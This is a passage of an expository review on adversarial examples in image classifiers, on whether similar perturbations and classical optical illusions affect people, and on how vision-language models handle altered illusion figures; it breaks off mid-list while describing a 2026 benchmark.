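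Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, pointed out that the argument applies to any classifier, human or machine, that sometimes errs on noisy images. People do make such errors, so it may be inevitable that some slightly altered images fool them. Those images would be hard to find, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person, and they need not be the same images that fool networks.

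### Whether natural images meet the conditions

Points on the spheres spread out evenly in every direction, but natural images do not. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters by constructing an imaginary error set for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So geometry and the error rate alone do not force errors to be as close to digits as they are. Digits vary mostly along about 100 directions, so an error set at the far end of the longest one can be small yet far from the digits on average.

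Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general theorem, which depends on how tightly the images of a class cluster. They treated an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 would mean that its images are spread evenly over the whole cube. If a classifier gives the class's label to less than half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either mislabelled or within a distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

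1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If U is moderate, this is practically 1 even for small ε. But suppose the images of a class use only half of each pixel's range. For a 224 by 224 colour image, U is then at least 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 182, which means changing the pixel values by nearly half of their range on average. The theorem also does not require the altered image to still belong to its original class, so a perfect classifier satisfies it by correctly changing its answer when the picture has become something else.

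Shafahi and colleagues called the question of inevitability "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data and on how one measures a perturbation. They also showed that increasing the resolution of MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best possible classifier exactly as robust as before, relative to the size of the image. But ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which points to a weakness in training.

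In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected a misprint in the original formula and measured how tightly real photographs cluster. They fitted a box around each class of images, using at least 30,000 altered copies per class, and calculated its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the volume was that of a box covering about 45% of the range in each dimension. At 96 by 96 pixels, the equivalent box covered about 5% of each range. With volumes this small, the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations of realistic size. The volumes are rough estimates, because copies of a few hundred photographs are a poor sample of all possible seed photographs, but they fall short of what a useful guarantee would require by an enormous margin.

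Yet networks did become easier to fool as resolution rose. Fooling one classifier built on CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, took only a tenth as much mean squared change at 400 by 400 pixels as at 64 by 64. A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are tightly clustered and far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check that separation for all natural images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised a related objection to all arguments of this type, which is that natural images might sit in the middle of a high-dimensional region even though most of the region lies near its edge. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, and that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find.

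The spheres are an example of this, because a perfect classifier exists and the theorem does not apply to it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) described another method that produces a robust classifier for the spheres, although it is very hard to make standard networks robust on them.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is shifted very slightly toward the label.

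If each of 10,000 weak features leans toward the correct label by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, each one is nearly useless alone. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it indicates the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can reverse all the leans, so that the average indicates the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A change of that size hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

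In some examples the strong feature points to +1 while the weak features point to −1. In ordinary data the label of such an example is almost certainly −1, because the strong feature is wrong far more often than the average of the weak ones. Under attack the label is probably +1, and the classifier cannot tell whether an example has been attacked. If it follows the strong feature in a share q of such cases, it gets about 0.05q of ordinary examples wrong and about 0.95q of attacked examples right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% average-case accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More training data cannot help, because the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy is part of the task itself.

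*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that these are not proper adversarial examples. After the attack, the evidence favours the other label, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the classes in standard image datasets are well separated, so some classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. It called the trade-off between the two "not intrinsic".

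Neither objection establishes what happens in training. Tsipras and colleagues noted that even when a perfect classifier exists, networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training makes those features useless. In their experiments, adversarial training improved average-case accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. They also suggested that people score below networks on some benchmarks because people ignore such features.

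### How large a robust network has to be

A network might also be fragile because it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a network with p parameters that fits N training examples with n input values each, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

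L ≥ √(N·n / p).

Fitting the examples at all takes roughly N parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with an L that does not grow, takes about N·n.

The proof starts from one fixed smooth function and random labels. In high dimensions a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches both kinds of label on all N examples is at most about e^(−N·n/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the examples, p must be at least about N·n/L², which is the law rearranged.

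Bubeck and Sellke then made what they called a "highly speculative" estimate for real data. They replaced the number of pixels in the law with a smaller effective dimension, since natural images do not vary freely in every pixel. By this estimate, a robust network for MNIST needs one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust networks had needed between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion, whereas the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to one billion.

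The law applies only if the labels contain some randomness and the network fits the training examples so closely that it fits some of that randomness too, so it may not apply to a network whose training is stopped early. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any smooth function of them stays very close to its average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped this condition, but its bound for general networks loses the factor n, so it no longer requires a robust network to be much larger than an ordinary one.

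Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proved that the original bound still holds under a weaker form of concentration if the network does not have too many parameters for its number of examples. For very large networks, which do not meet that condition, the guaranteed requirement falls from about N·n parameters to about N·√n. Peter also constructed inputs for which this loss actually occurs. Size may not be enough to make a network robust, since Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed fragile however large it became. The law is therefore a reason to expect small networks to be fragile, but it does not guarantee that large ones will be robust.

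### Which errors occur, and why networks share them

Two networks could each mislabel 1% of a sphere, one in a cap at the north pole and the other in a cap at the south pole. Both would have errors close to almost every point, as the theorem requires, but no error in common. The theorem therefore cannot explain transfer, or why a network labels an altered image of a panda as a gibbon rather than a teapot.

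The task of Tsipras and colleagues does help explain why errors transfer between classifiers. Every classifier trained for accuracy on it learns to use the same weak features, so reversing those features fools all of them. As in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the shared errors come from patterns in the data, which the geometric theorems leave out.

Part of the vulnerability may come from the networks' design. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have adversarial examples even when their weights are random. Such networks have not been trained, so their vulnerability cannot come from features of the training data.

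*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposed another geometric explanation. The researchers started from random noise and used the gradient to change it until a CIFAR-10 network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. The results mostly still looked like noise, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, whereas photographs of one category varied in about 10. If the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had about 250.

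On this view, the problem is that networks classify far too many images as cats, and a network with a smaller "cat" region could avoid it. But the evidence is partly circular. If a network's "cat" region is close to every starting point, the search stops early and the images keep most of their random noise, which varies in every direction. Closeness therefore raises the measured number of dimensions, so the correlation between the two does not show that having more dimensions makes the region closer.

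## People shown the images that fool networks

If people have adversarial examples too, as the argument from noise suggests, researchers may be able to find them by searching for images that fool substitute networks and testing whether those images also fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that nobody had yet tested this thoroughly, and they designed an experiment to make the images as likely as possible to fool people.

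### Images on screen for 63 milliseconds

The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They put a layer in front of each network that imitates the retina by blurring the image more toward its edges. This kept the search from relying on fine detail that a person looking at the centre of the picture could not see. Two networks not used in the search mislabelled the resulting images between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the type of image.

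The 38 participants had to decide whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns that interfere with further processing of the picture. People make many mistakes under these conditions even with ordinary photographs, so a weak influence on their choices can show up in the error rate. The short display also leaves later stages of the visual system little time to send signals back to earlier ones, and the networks had no such feedback.

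With ε at 32, the perturbations were visible, so they might have caused errors just by degrading the picture. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed photographs with the perturbation flipped top to bottom. Flipping keeps the pixel changes the same size, but they no longer line up with the object in the photograph. The flipped perturbation altered the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. If people reacted only to the loss of quality, both versions should cause about the same number of errors, but people made more errors with the unflipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues, who published the same data again in 2023, put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the unflipped version and 13 did not.

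Flipping does not rule out that the original perturbation covers up something important, such as the outline of a snout. Another part of the experiment therefore gave participants only wrong answers to choose from. They might see an aeroplane with a perturbation toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding part of the aeroplane would give them no reason to prefer "dog". In all three groups of images, people chose the category that the perturbation aimed at more often than chance. The effect was significant among their faster answers but not among their slowest.

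When people had unlimited time, they generally gave the original label. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback between stages of the visual system may protect people, in which case engineers could try to copy it. Alternatively, people may still be highly vulnerable to other perturbations that a search through networks without feedback cannot find. In a later version of the cat-and-dog test with no time limit, 50 people still made slightly more errors with the original perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues concede that hidden detail might therefore explain part of the first result.

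### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much fainter perturbations, with ε between 2 and 16, and let people look for as long as they liked. Hardly anyone mistakes a cat for a dog under those conditions, because they can see which animal it is. The researchers therefore showed two copies of one photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Since both copies showed the same object, people could not use the object to choose between them.

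The researchers ran three experiments of this kind, each with a different pair of copies. The lean is the percentage of the time that people chose the copy the networks favoured, minus 50, and is given as a 95% confidence interval.

| The two copies | Participants | Lean (percentage points) | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered toward its true category, one away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 | One copy may simply be sharper |
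| One altered toward a wrong category, one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 | One copy may look more distorted |
| Each altered toward a different wrong category | 389 | 5 to 7 | People may interpret an odd question in different ways |

The last experiment is the most convincing, because it used the same pair of images with two different questions. Participants might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, and in another block of trials, which looked more like a truck. Anyone who picked the sharper or more distorted copy would pick the same one both times. But people's choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. Such odd questions might make answers more random, but they cannot explain that shift.

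The effect is real but very small. At an ε of 2, people in the last experiment made the same choice as the networks 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used in the search did so 85.3% of the time. If every answer either followed the perturbation or was a coin toss, then 4% of people's answers followed it, compared with about 71% of the network's. It took hundreds of participants to distinguish 52% from chance.

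These experiments show that people can extract a little information from a perturbation that looks like noise when nothing else in the picture helps them choose. This is different from being fooled, and people made few errors when they had to label single images, even at an ε of 16. That people can use the perturbations at all agrees with the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real evidence about categories. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, and that networks give these patterns far more weight.

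The researchers also compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from self-attention networks, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly. When people had to choose between the two, they chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its perturbations had more structure along the edges of objects, and the self-attention networks relied slightly more on shape. The small effects in these experiments might therefore be partly due to using networks that were a poor substitute for human vision.

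### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects by changing the substitute network. Their networks were all ResNet50s and differed only in whether, and how strongly, they had been adversarially trained. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

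The researchers limited the length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of length 30 or less hardly affects what people report, and perturbations of length 30 from the ordinary network had almost no effect either. But those from an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Varying the display time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

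A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes every value by about 20 steps on the 0–255 scale, well above the limits in most attacks on networks. Size alone does not explain the result, because the adversarially trained network also put its changes where people notice them. The perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues could be as long as 49 on the same scale, yet they changed far fewer answers. In the new experiment, the ordinary network failed at the same length at which the adversarially trained one succeeded.

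This raises the problem of what counts as an error. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the original photograph's label as wrong. But a search that can make changes of this size may effectively draw parts of a bird onto a picture of a dog, and a person who then reports a bird is describing the new picture reasonably well. Elsayed and colleagues chose their perturbations so that people with unlimited time would still give the original label. By that standard, many of Gaziv and colleagues' images are no longer pictures of the original animal. Surprisingly, this takes a change of less than a quarter of the usual distance between two photographs.

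Work on monkeys had suggested that adversarially trained networks might be better substitutes. Gaziv and colleagues describe *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which compared units in such networks with recording sites at the corresponding stage of the monkey visual system. The two were about equally sensitive to small perturbations. The networks also predicted directions in which very small changes to an image would strongly affect the recorded responses. If single neurons can be this sensitive while the animal's perception stays stable, some of that stability must come from how the brain combines their responses.

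Fitting a network to brain data does not have the same benefit as adversarial training. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used 14 networks to build models that predict activity in brain scans from a network's internal values. The models predicted about equally well, yet a perturbation too faint for people to notice could push the predicted response of a face-selective brain area far outside its normal range. The predictions changed much less in models built on adversarially trained networks. Perturbations designed on those models also carried over better to other models than perturbations designed on ordinary ones, which often failed to affect other models. Nobody has shown these images to people in a scanner, so it is still an assumption that the brain does not share the models' fragility.

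### Where robust networks and people disagree

A network that helps researchers find changes people can see can still sort many images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences directly. For each picture, they took two adversarially trained networks and two categories, such as lion and race car. An evolutionary search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one network labelled the picture "lion" and the other "race car". They made 1,008 pictures this way using four networks, and 60 people chose between the two categories, giving ten answers per picture.

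People mostly agreed with each other. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while the four networks' labels predicted it only 49% to 51% of the time. The networks' scores had to average 50%, because anyone who agreed with one network in a pair disagreed with the other, but the individual scores could have differed. In a simulation, a network that sorted images as people do scored about 86%, which lowered the others' scores. None of the real networks scored much higher than the rest.

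The results for networks the search had not targeted are easier to interpret. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks matched individual participants' answers on 67% of the pictures on average, whereas two participants matched each other on 81%. Networks that resisted attacks better did not match people more often. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to natural photographs, and many of their pictures lie farther away. Gaziv's team stayed nearer to photographs and searched for changes that strongly affected one network's answers, whether or not they would affect other networks. The two results are compatible because adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision in some respects but leaves large differences in others.

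### Guessing what a network will answer

People might also be able to predict a network's mistake without making it themselves. Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) tested this mainly with fooling images, which are abstract patterns or noise that a network confidently labels as some object. Participants were asked to pick the network's label for each image from a list. In an experiment with 48 images and 48 labels, about nine in ten participants chose the network's label more often than chance, which seemed to show that people and networks classify such images in similar ways.

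Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the method of counting made agreement look much stronger than it was. Chance in that experiment was one match in 48, so participants with as few as two matches counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. By this count, random answers would have produced an agreement rate of about 45%. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

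Ten percent is still five times chance, so people were getting some information from the images. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that they were using simple features, such as colour, to rule out most of the labels. One image, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. The curve makes "volcano" a good guess when the other labels are chosen at random, but it doesn't help people choose between "volcano" and labels that could fit it equally well, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

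The researchers showed people ten images, with four possible labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When all four labels suited the image's simple features, agreement fell to 28.5%, with 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen its label from 1,000 options with more than 99% confidence. The researchers picked the competing labels to make the task hard, so people may have seen useful features in the images even though those features did not single out the network's label.

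Agreement was even lower for other images. Dujmović and colleagues made noise-like images to fool two ImageNet networks, and people chose the networks' labels no more often than chance. Their final experiment used images that at least nine out of ten networks labeled the same way. If people and networks shared the relevant features, people should have been especially likely to choose the same labels for these images. Given competing labels to choose from, they picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

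People did agree with the networks on some images, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence. But this agreement did not extend to whole categories. When the researchers swapped in other images that the same network had labelled the same way with equal confidence, agreement could drop below chance. So people can sometimes work out what a network will answer, but mostly by guessing from a short list.

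### Are adversarial examples illusions?

Elsayed and colleagues described their images as "a new class of illusions" shared by networks and the human brain. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, rejected the comparison. An illusion such as the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to switch between two orientations, depends on one particular arrangement of lines. But an attacker can take almost any photograph and find a tiny change that makes a network give it almost any chosen wrong label. If people had such weaknesses, Wichmann and Geirhos would accept them as a new type of illusion, but no known illusion meets the definition of an adversarial example.

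They also thought that many readers had concluded too much from the experiment of Elsayed and colleagues. People saw the images so briefly that they classified only about three quarters of the unaltered photographs correctly, when guessing would give half. The pictures were large enough to extend into the edge of the visual field, where vision is poor, and the pairs of categories were closely related. That people mistook some cats for dogs under these conditions is little evidence about whether a faint perturbation could make them mistake a banana for a crocodile.

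Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation with an ε of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, can make people see a crocodile in a photograph of bananas. They proposed testing this by having people look straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between the two labels. An ordinary ResNet50 easily fails this test. They expect people to pass because human vision relies heavily on shape, which such a small perturbation cannot change much.

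In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) added that illusions take skill and effort to design, while one step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network. Borji also argued that the two kinds of error differ in their consequences. Human vision gives up a little accuracy on a tiny range of images to be very reliable on the rest, and people rarely come to harm by misjudging a shade of gray. A network's errors occur on inputs close to ordinary ones and could cause an accident.

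The comparison may be unfair, because people who design illusions work without a gradient. If researchers could compute one for a brain, they might find illusions near every photograph too. Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge part of this, and add that people's answers vary between trials and depend on what they saw before, which also hinders the usual search methods. Reznik and colleagues mention a related suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person may have individual weaknesses that stay hidden because searching for them in one observer is so hard.

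The reply is more than an excuse for failed attempts to fool people, because it implies that effects on people should grow as researchers find better substitutes for the human visual system. The experiment of Gaziv and colleagues supports this, since switching from an ordinary to an adversarially trained network raised the effect from almost nothing to 90%. The experiment does not refute the crocodile conjecture, however. The conjecture's limit, an ε of 0.01, allows a perturbation of length 3.9 at most for an image of that size. Even with the best network, the share of people reporting the targeted animal did not reach 10% until the length was about 9. The faintest perturbations of Veerabadran and colleagues fall within the limit, but they shifted choices between two copies of a picture by only about two points.

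The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Gaziv and colleagues started from arbitrary photographs and still changed most of people's answers, so people's errors are not confined to a few famous illusions. But nobody has found a nearly invisible change that makes people see a different object, and such changes are what make adversarial examples so strange in networks.

### Searching for new illusions by gradient

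Researchers can also use the gradient of a model that they built specifically to describe human vision. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, tried this with models in which seeing is a form of statistical inference. The viewer begins with expectations about which scenes are common and combines them with the image according to Bayes' rule:

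p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) · p(scene).

The first factor on the right is how likely the scene is to produce this image, and the second is how common the scene is. An illusion occurs when an unusual scene produces an image that a more common scene would explain better.

Chandra and colleagues illustrated the search with a thermometer. Suppose that summer highs in San Francisco average 70 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 2. If it reads 100, the best estimate of the true temperature is

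(70/5² + 100/2²) / (1/5² + 1/2²) ≈ 95.9,

because such a hot day is so unlikely. Someone who wants the model to conclude that it is 100 degrees has to work backward from that belief to the reading that would cause it, which is 104.8. In this case simple algebra gives the answer. For images, the researchers wrote a programming language that computes gradients through the whole process of inference, so that they could adjust the scene step by step until the model reached the wrong conclusion.

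Their main inspiration was "The Dress", a 2015 photograph of a blue and black dress that about a third of viewers see as white and gold. The colour of the light reaching the eye depends on both the fabric and the lighting, and people seem to make different assumptions about the lighting. The researchers' model had to estimate the two colours of a set of rubber erasers under a lamp whose colour and brightness were also unknown. Gradient descent then changed the lamp and the erasers to make the model's estimates as wrong as possible.

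The searches mostly ended in one of three types of image, and the researchers showed people two examples of each. They recruited 60 participants and kept the answers of the 35 who passed attention checks. People reported similar colours for images that the model judged correctly, but their reports for the six new images varied widely, as with "The Dress". Participants were not limited to a fraction of a second, and they chose from the full range of colours instead of a short list, so the effect does not depend on the special conditions that earlier experiments needed.

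Most people err in the same way when they see an illusion in the usual sense, so an image that viewers disagree about is not quite the same thing. Chandra and colleagues expected disagreement because their model had a single fixed set of expectations, and only people with similar expectations should make the same mistakes. They also searched for illusions of size and found a picture of two tables that seem to be stacked, although one is far behind the other. A third search produced faces whose expression appears to change when the light comes from the opposite side. The researchers judged the tables and faces by eye and did not test them on other people. Only about 10 of 100 searches for faces gave a convincing result.

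These results weaken Borji's argument from effort, since a computer found the new illusions in minutes once it had a suitable model. They do not address Wichmann and Geirhos's argument, because the search could choose the whole scene instead of staying close to a given photograph. A more direct test would be to search for the smallest change that makes people misjudge an arbitrary photograph. That would need a model that matches human vision on photographs in general, but each of Chandra and colleagues' models covers only one narrow kind of scene. Even for faces, the most common reason the search failed was that the model did not make the mistakes people make. In unusual lighting it recognised the expression more reliably than a person would, so the search missed illusions that would probably have worked on people.

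## Classical optical illusions shown to networks

Researchers have also tested networks on figures long known to fool people. Image classifiers are hard to test this way because they have no label for "the left square looks darker". But some networks turn one image into another, so researchers can give them an illusion and compare the greys in the output with what people report.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained three small convolutional networks, one to remove random noise from photographs, one to sharpen blurred photographs and one to correct for coloured lighting. None of the networks learned from human judgements. The researchers then showed them five classical figures, most of which make identical grey patches look lighter or darker depending on their surroundings. The noise-removing and sharpening networks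 each reproduced the direction of the human effect in four of the five, and the lighting network did so in three. The sharpening and lighting networks also reversed the effect in one figure.

Enlarging the pattern weakened the noise-removing network's illusion, as it does in people. Shrinking the pattern also weakened the network's illusion, although it strengthens the illusion in people.

### Why photographs would teach a network illusions

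A network that removes noise has to estimate each pixel's true value from an unreliable reading. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the surroundings help. Suppose the reading is r, the average of the surroundings is m, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and true values typically differ from their surroundings by τ. In the simplest case, the best estimate is

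(r/σ² + m/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²),

which is the formula for the San Francisco thermometer with different letters. The networks trained on noise with σ = 25 on the 0–255 scale. If τ is 50, the estimate is 0.8r + 0.2m. A grey patch of 128 then comes out as 148 on a light background of 228, and as 108 on a dark background of 28. On noisy photographs this correction lowers the average error. An illusion figure has no noise, so the correction only makes two identical greys differ.

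A follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019), found that simple networks behave much like a weighted average. A fixed linear filter accounted for about 95% of their response. The filter separated brightness from two colour scales, roughly pink to green and orange to blue, much as human vision does, although nobody designed the networks to do so. These networks matched the direction of the human effect in about 80% of cases.

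The formula also suggests that such networks should differ from people on some figures, because it shifts a patch toward its surroundings, an effect vision scientists call assimilation. People see assimilation in some intricate patterns, but with a plain grey patch on a plain background they see the opposite effect, contrast, so the patch looks darker on white than on black. To test this, the researchers copied a standard colour vision experiment. They put a coloured patch on a coloured background and searched for the patch colour that would give the same output on a neutral background. In networks with four hidden layers, the shift was about as large as in people, but toward the background colour instead of away from it. The 80% match therefore depends partly on which figures the researchers chose.

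A much more accurate noise remover, with 17 layers, hardly had the illusions. It left only 2% of the clean image unrecovered, compared with 10% or 11% for the simpler networks, and it passed the illusion figures through almost unchanged. One reason the researchers give is that the figures contain no noise to remove.

### Motion in a still picture

More training had the opposite effect on a network that predicts video. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of a video, using about five hours of footage from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes, a still picture of patterned rings that most people see turning, and measured the motion between the first two frames it predicted.

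PredNet predicted that the rings would turn in the direction people see. In a picture with four rings, it predicted that some would turn clockwise and others anticlockwise, again as people report. It predicted hardly any rotation for control rings with the same shapes and colours, which people see as still. PredNet learned to predict the motion of a real propeller after about 40,000 frames of training, but the illusion appeared only after about 400,000, so too little training did not cause it. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues later tested networks of this type on 1,500 images and found that the networks separated a group of motion illusions from ordinary paintings and photographs (*Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, 2022).

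PredNet's design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Watanabe and colleagues took the result as support for the theory. But a network can share an illusion with people for a different reason. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, obtained the illusion from an array of standard motion detectors whose output levels off for strong signals. Their model neither learns nor predicts future frames, yet it also accounts for a weak reverse motion that people see at certain shades of grey. According to Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, there is no consensus on how to explain the snakes.

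### Recognising a famous figure

Vision-language models are easier to test because they can answer questions about how a picture looks. But their training data includes the famous illusions and their explanations. If a model outputs that two lines are equal but one looks longer, it may be repeating what people write about the Müller-Lyer figure.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on ten well-known illusions with the trick removed. In one picture, the Müller-Lyer arrows had very different lengths. In another, an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. People have no trouble with such pictures, but the leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of them as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all. That wording is misleading and might make a person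 hesitate too, but the models also made the mistake without it. They also described some of the plain control pictures as illusions.

Ullman suggests that the models were matching the pictures to similar ones from training. Language models have made a comparable mistake with the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river. Many treated it as the usual puzzle even when the boat had room for everything.

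In the Ebbinghaus figure, two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. People see a difference that is not there, while a model that has memorised the figure calls the circles equal even when they differ. VI-Probe, a 2026 benchmark, includes altered figures of this kind. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its results, in which models correctly called the circles equal in the original figure but still called them equal when one was larger.

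Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, found the same pattern on questions from VI-Probe. Without extra tools, models were almost perfect on the original figures and well below chance on the altered ones. They attribute this to the training data, where nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one. They then let a Gemini model draw on the pictures. To check whether a line was straight, the model usually drew a correct straight line beside it, but often still called a visibly curved line straight. Wang and Wang base this on reading the model's transcripts and give no count.

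Zha and colleagues got better results by changing the pictures before showing them to Claude Opus 4.6. For the Ebbinghaus figure, they cut out the two circles and laid a mirror image of one over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. The model answered 90.5% of 630 questions correctly when they combined changes like this with instructions tailored to each illusion and a majority vote over five answers. Models may therefore do much better when a picture no longer resembles the famous figure, although the changes also made the differences easier to see.

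Broader benchmarks are harder to interpret. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and more than 20 models on 1,004 questions about illusions and odd pictures, such as a hand with six fingers. People got 93.3% right, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 69.2%. Instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step did not raise its score of 55%. But on the questions about motion illusions, GPT-4 Turbo got 88% right without seeing the pictures, while GPT-4o got 20% right with them, so a high score on those questions doesn't show that a model examined the picture.

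*Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 650 photographs of real scenes that mislead people, to avoid figures the models may have memorised. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 59%. The photographs came from a search engine, so the models may still have seen some of them in training. The scores also combine recognising objects, describing scenes and explaining illusions, and a model can fail at any of these without being misled by the illusion.

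### Twenty-five illusions, reversed and removed

Eiji Watanabe, who led the PredNet study, designed a larger experiment to separate the effect of the picture from knowledge about famous illusions. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), Watanabe made new drawings of 25 illusions, each in a normal, a reversed and a control version. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the normal version might have outward fins on the top line, while the reversed version has them on the bottom line and the control has none. Four drawings of each version made 300 images.

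The questions came in eight levels:

- a false statement, for example that the line that normally looks shorter is slightly longer, followed by the question of which line looks longer
- the neutral question "Which line looks longer?"
- the same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances
- "Which line is actually longer?"
- the question about appearance again, after telling the model that the figure is an illusion
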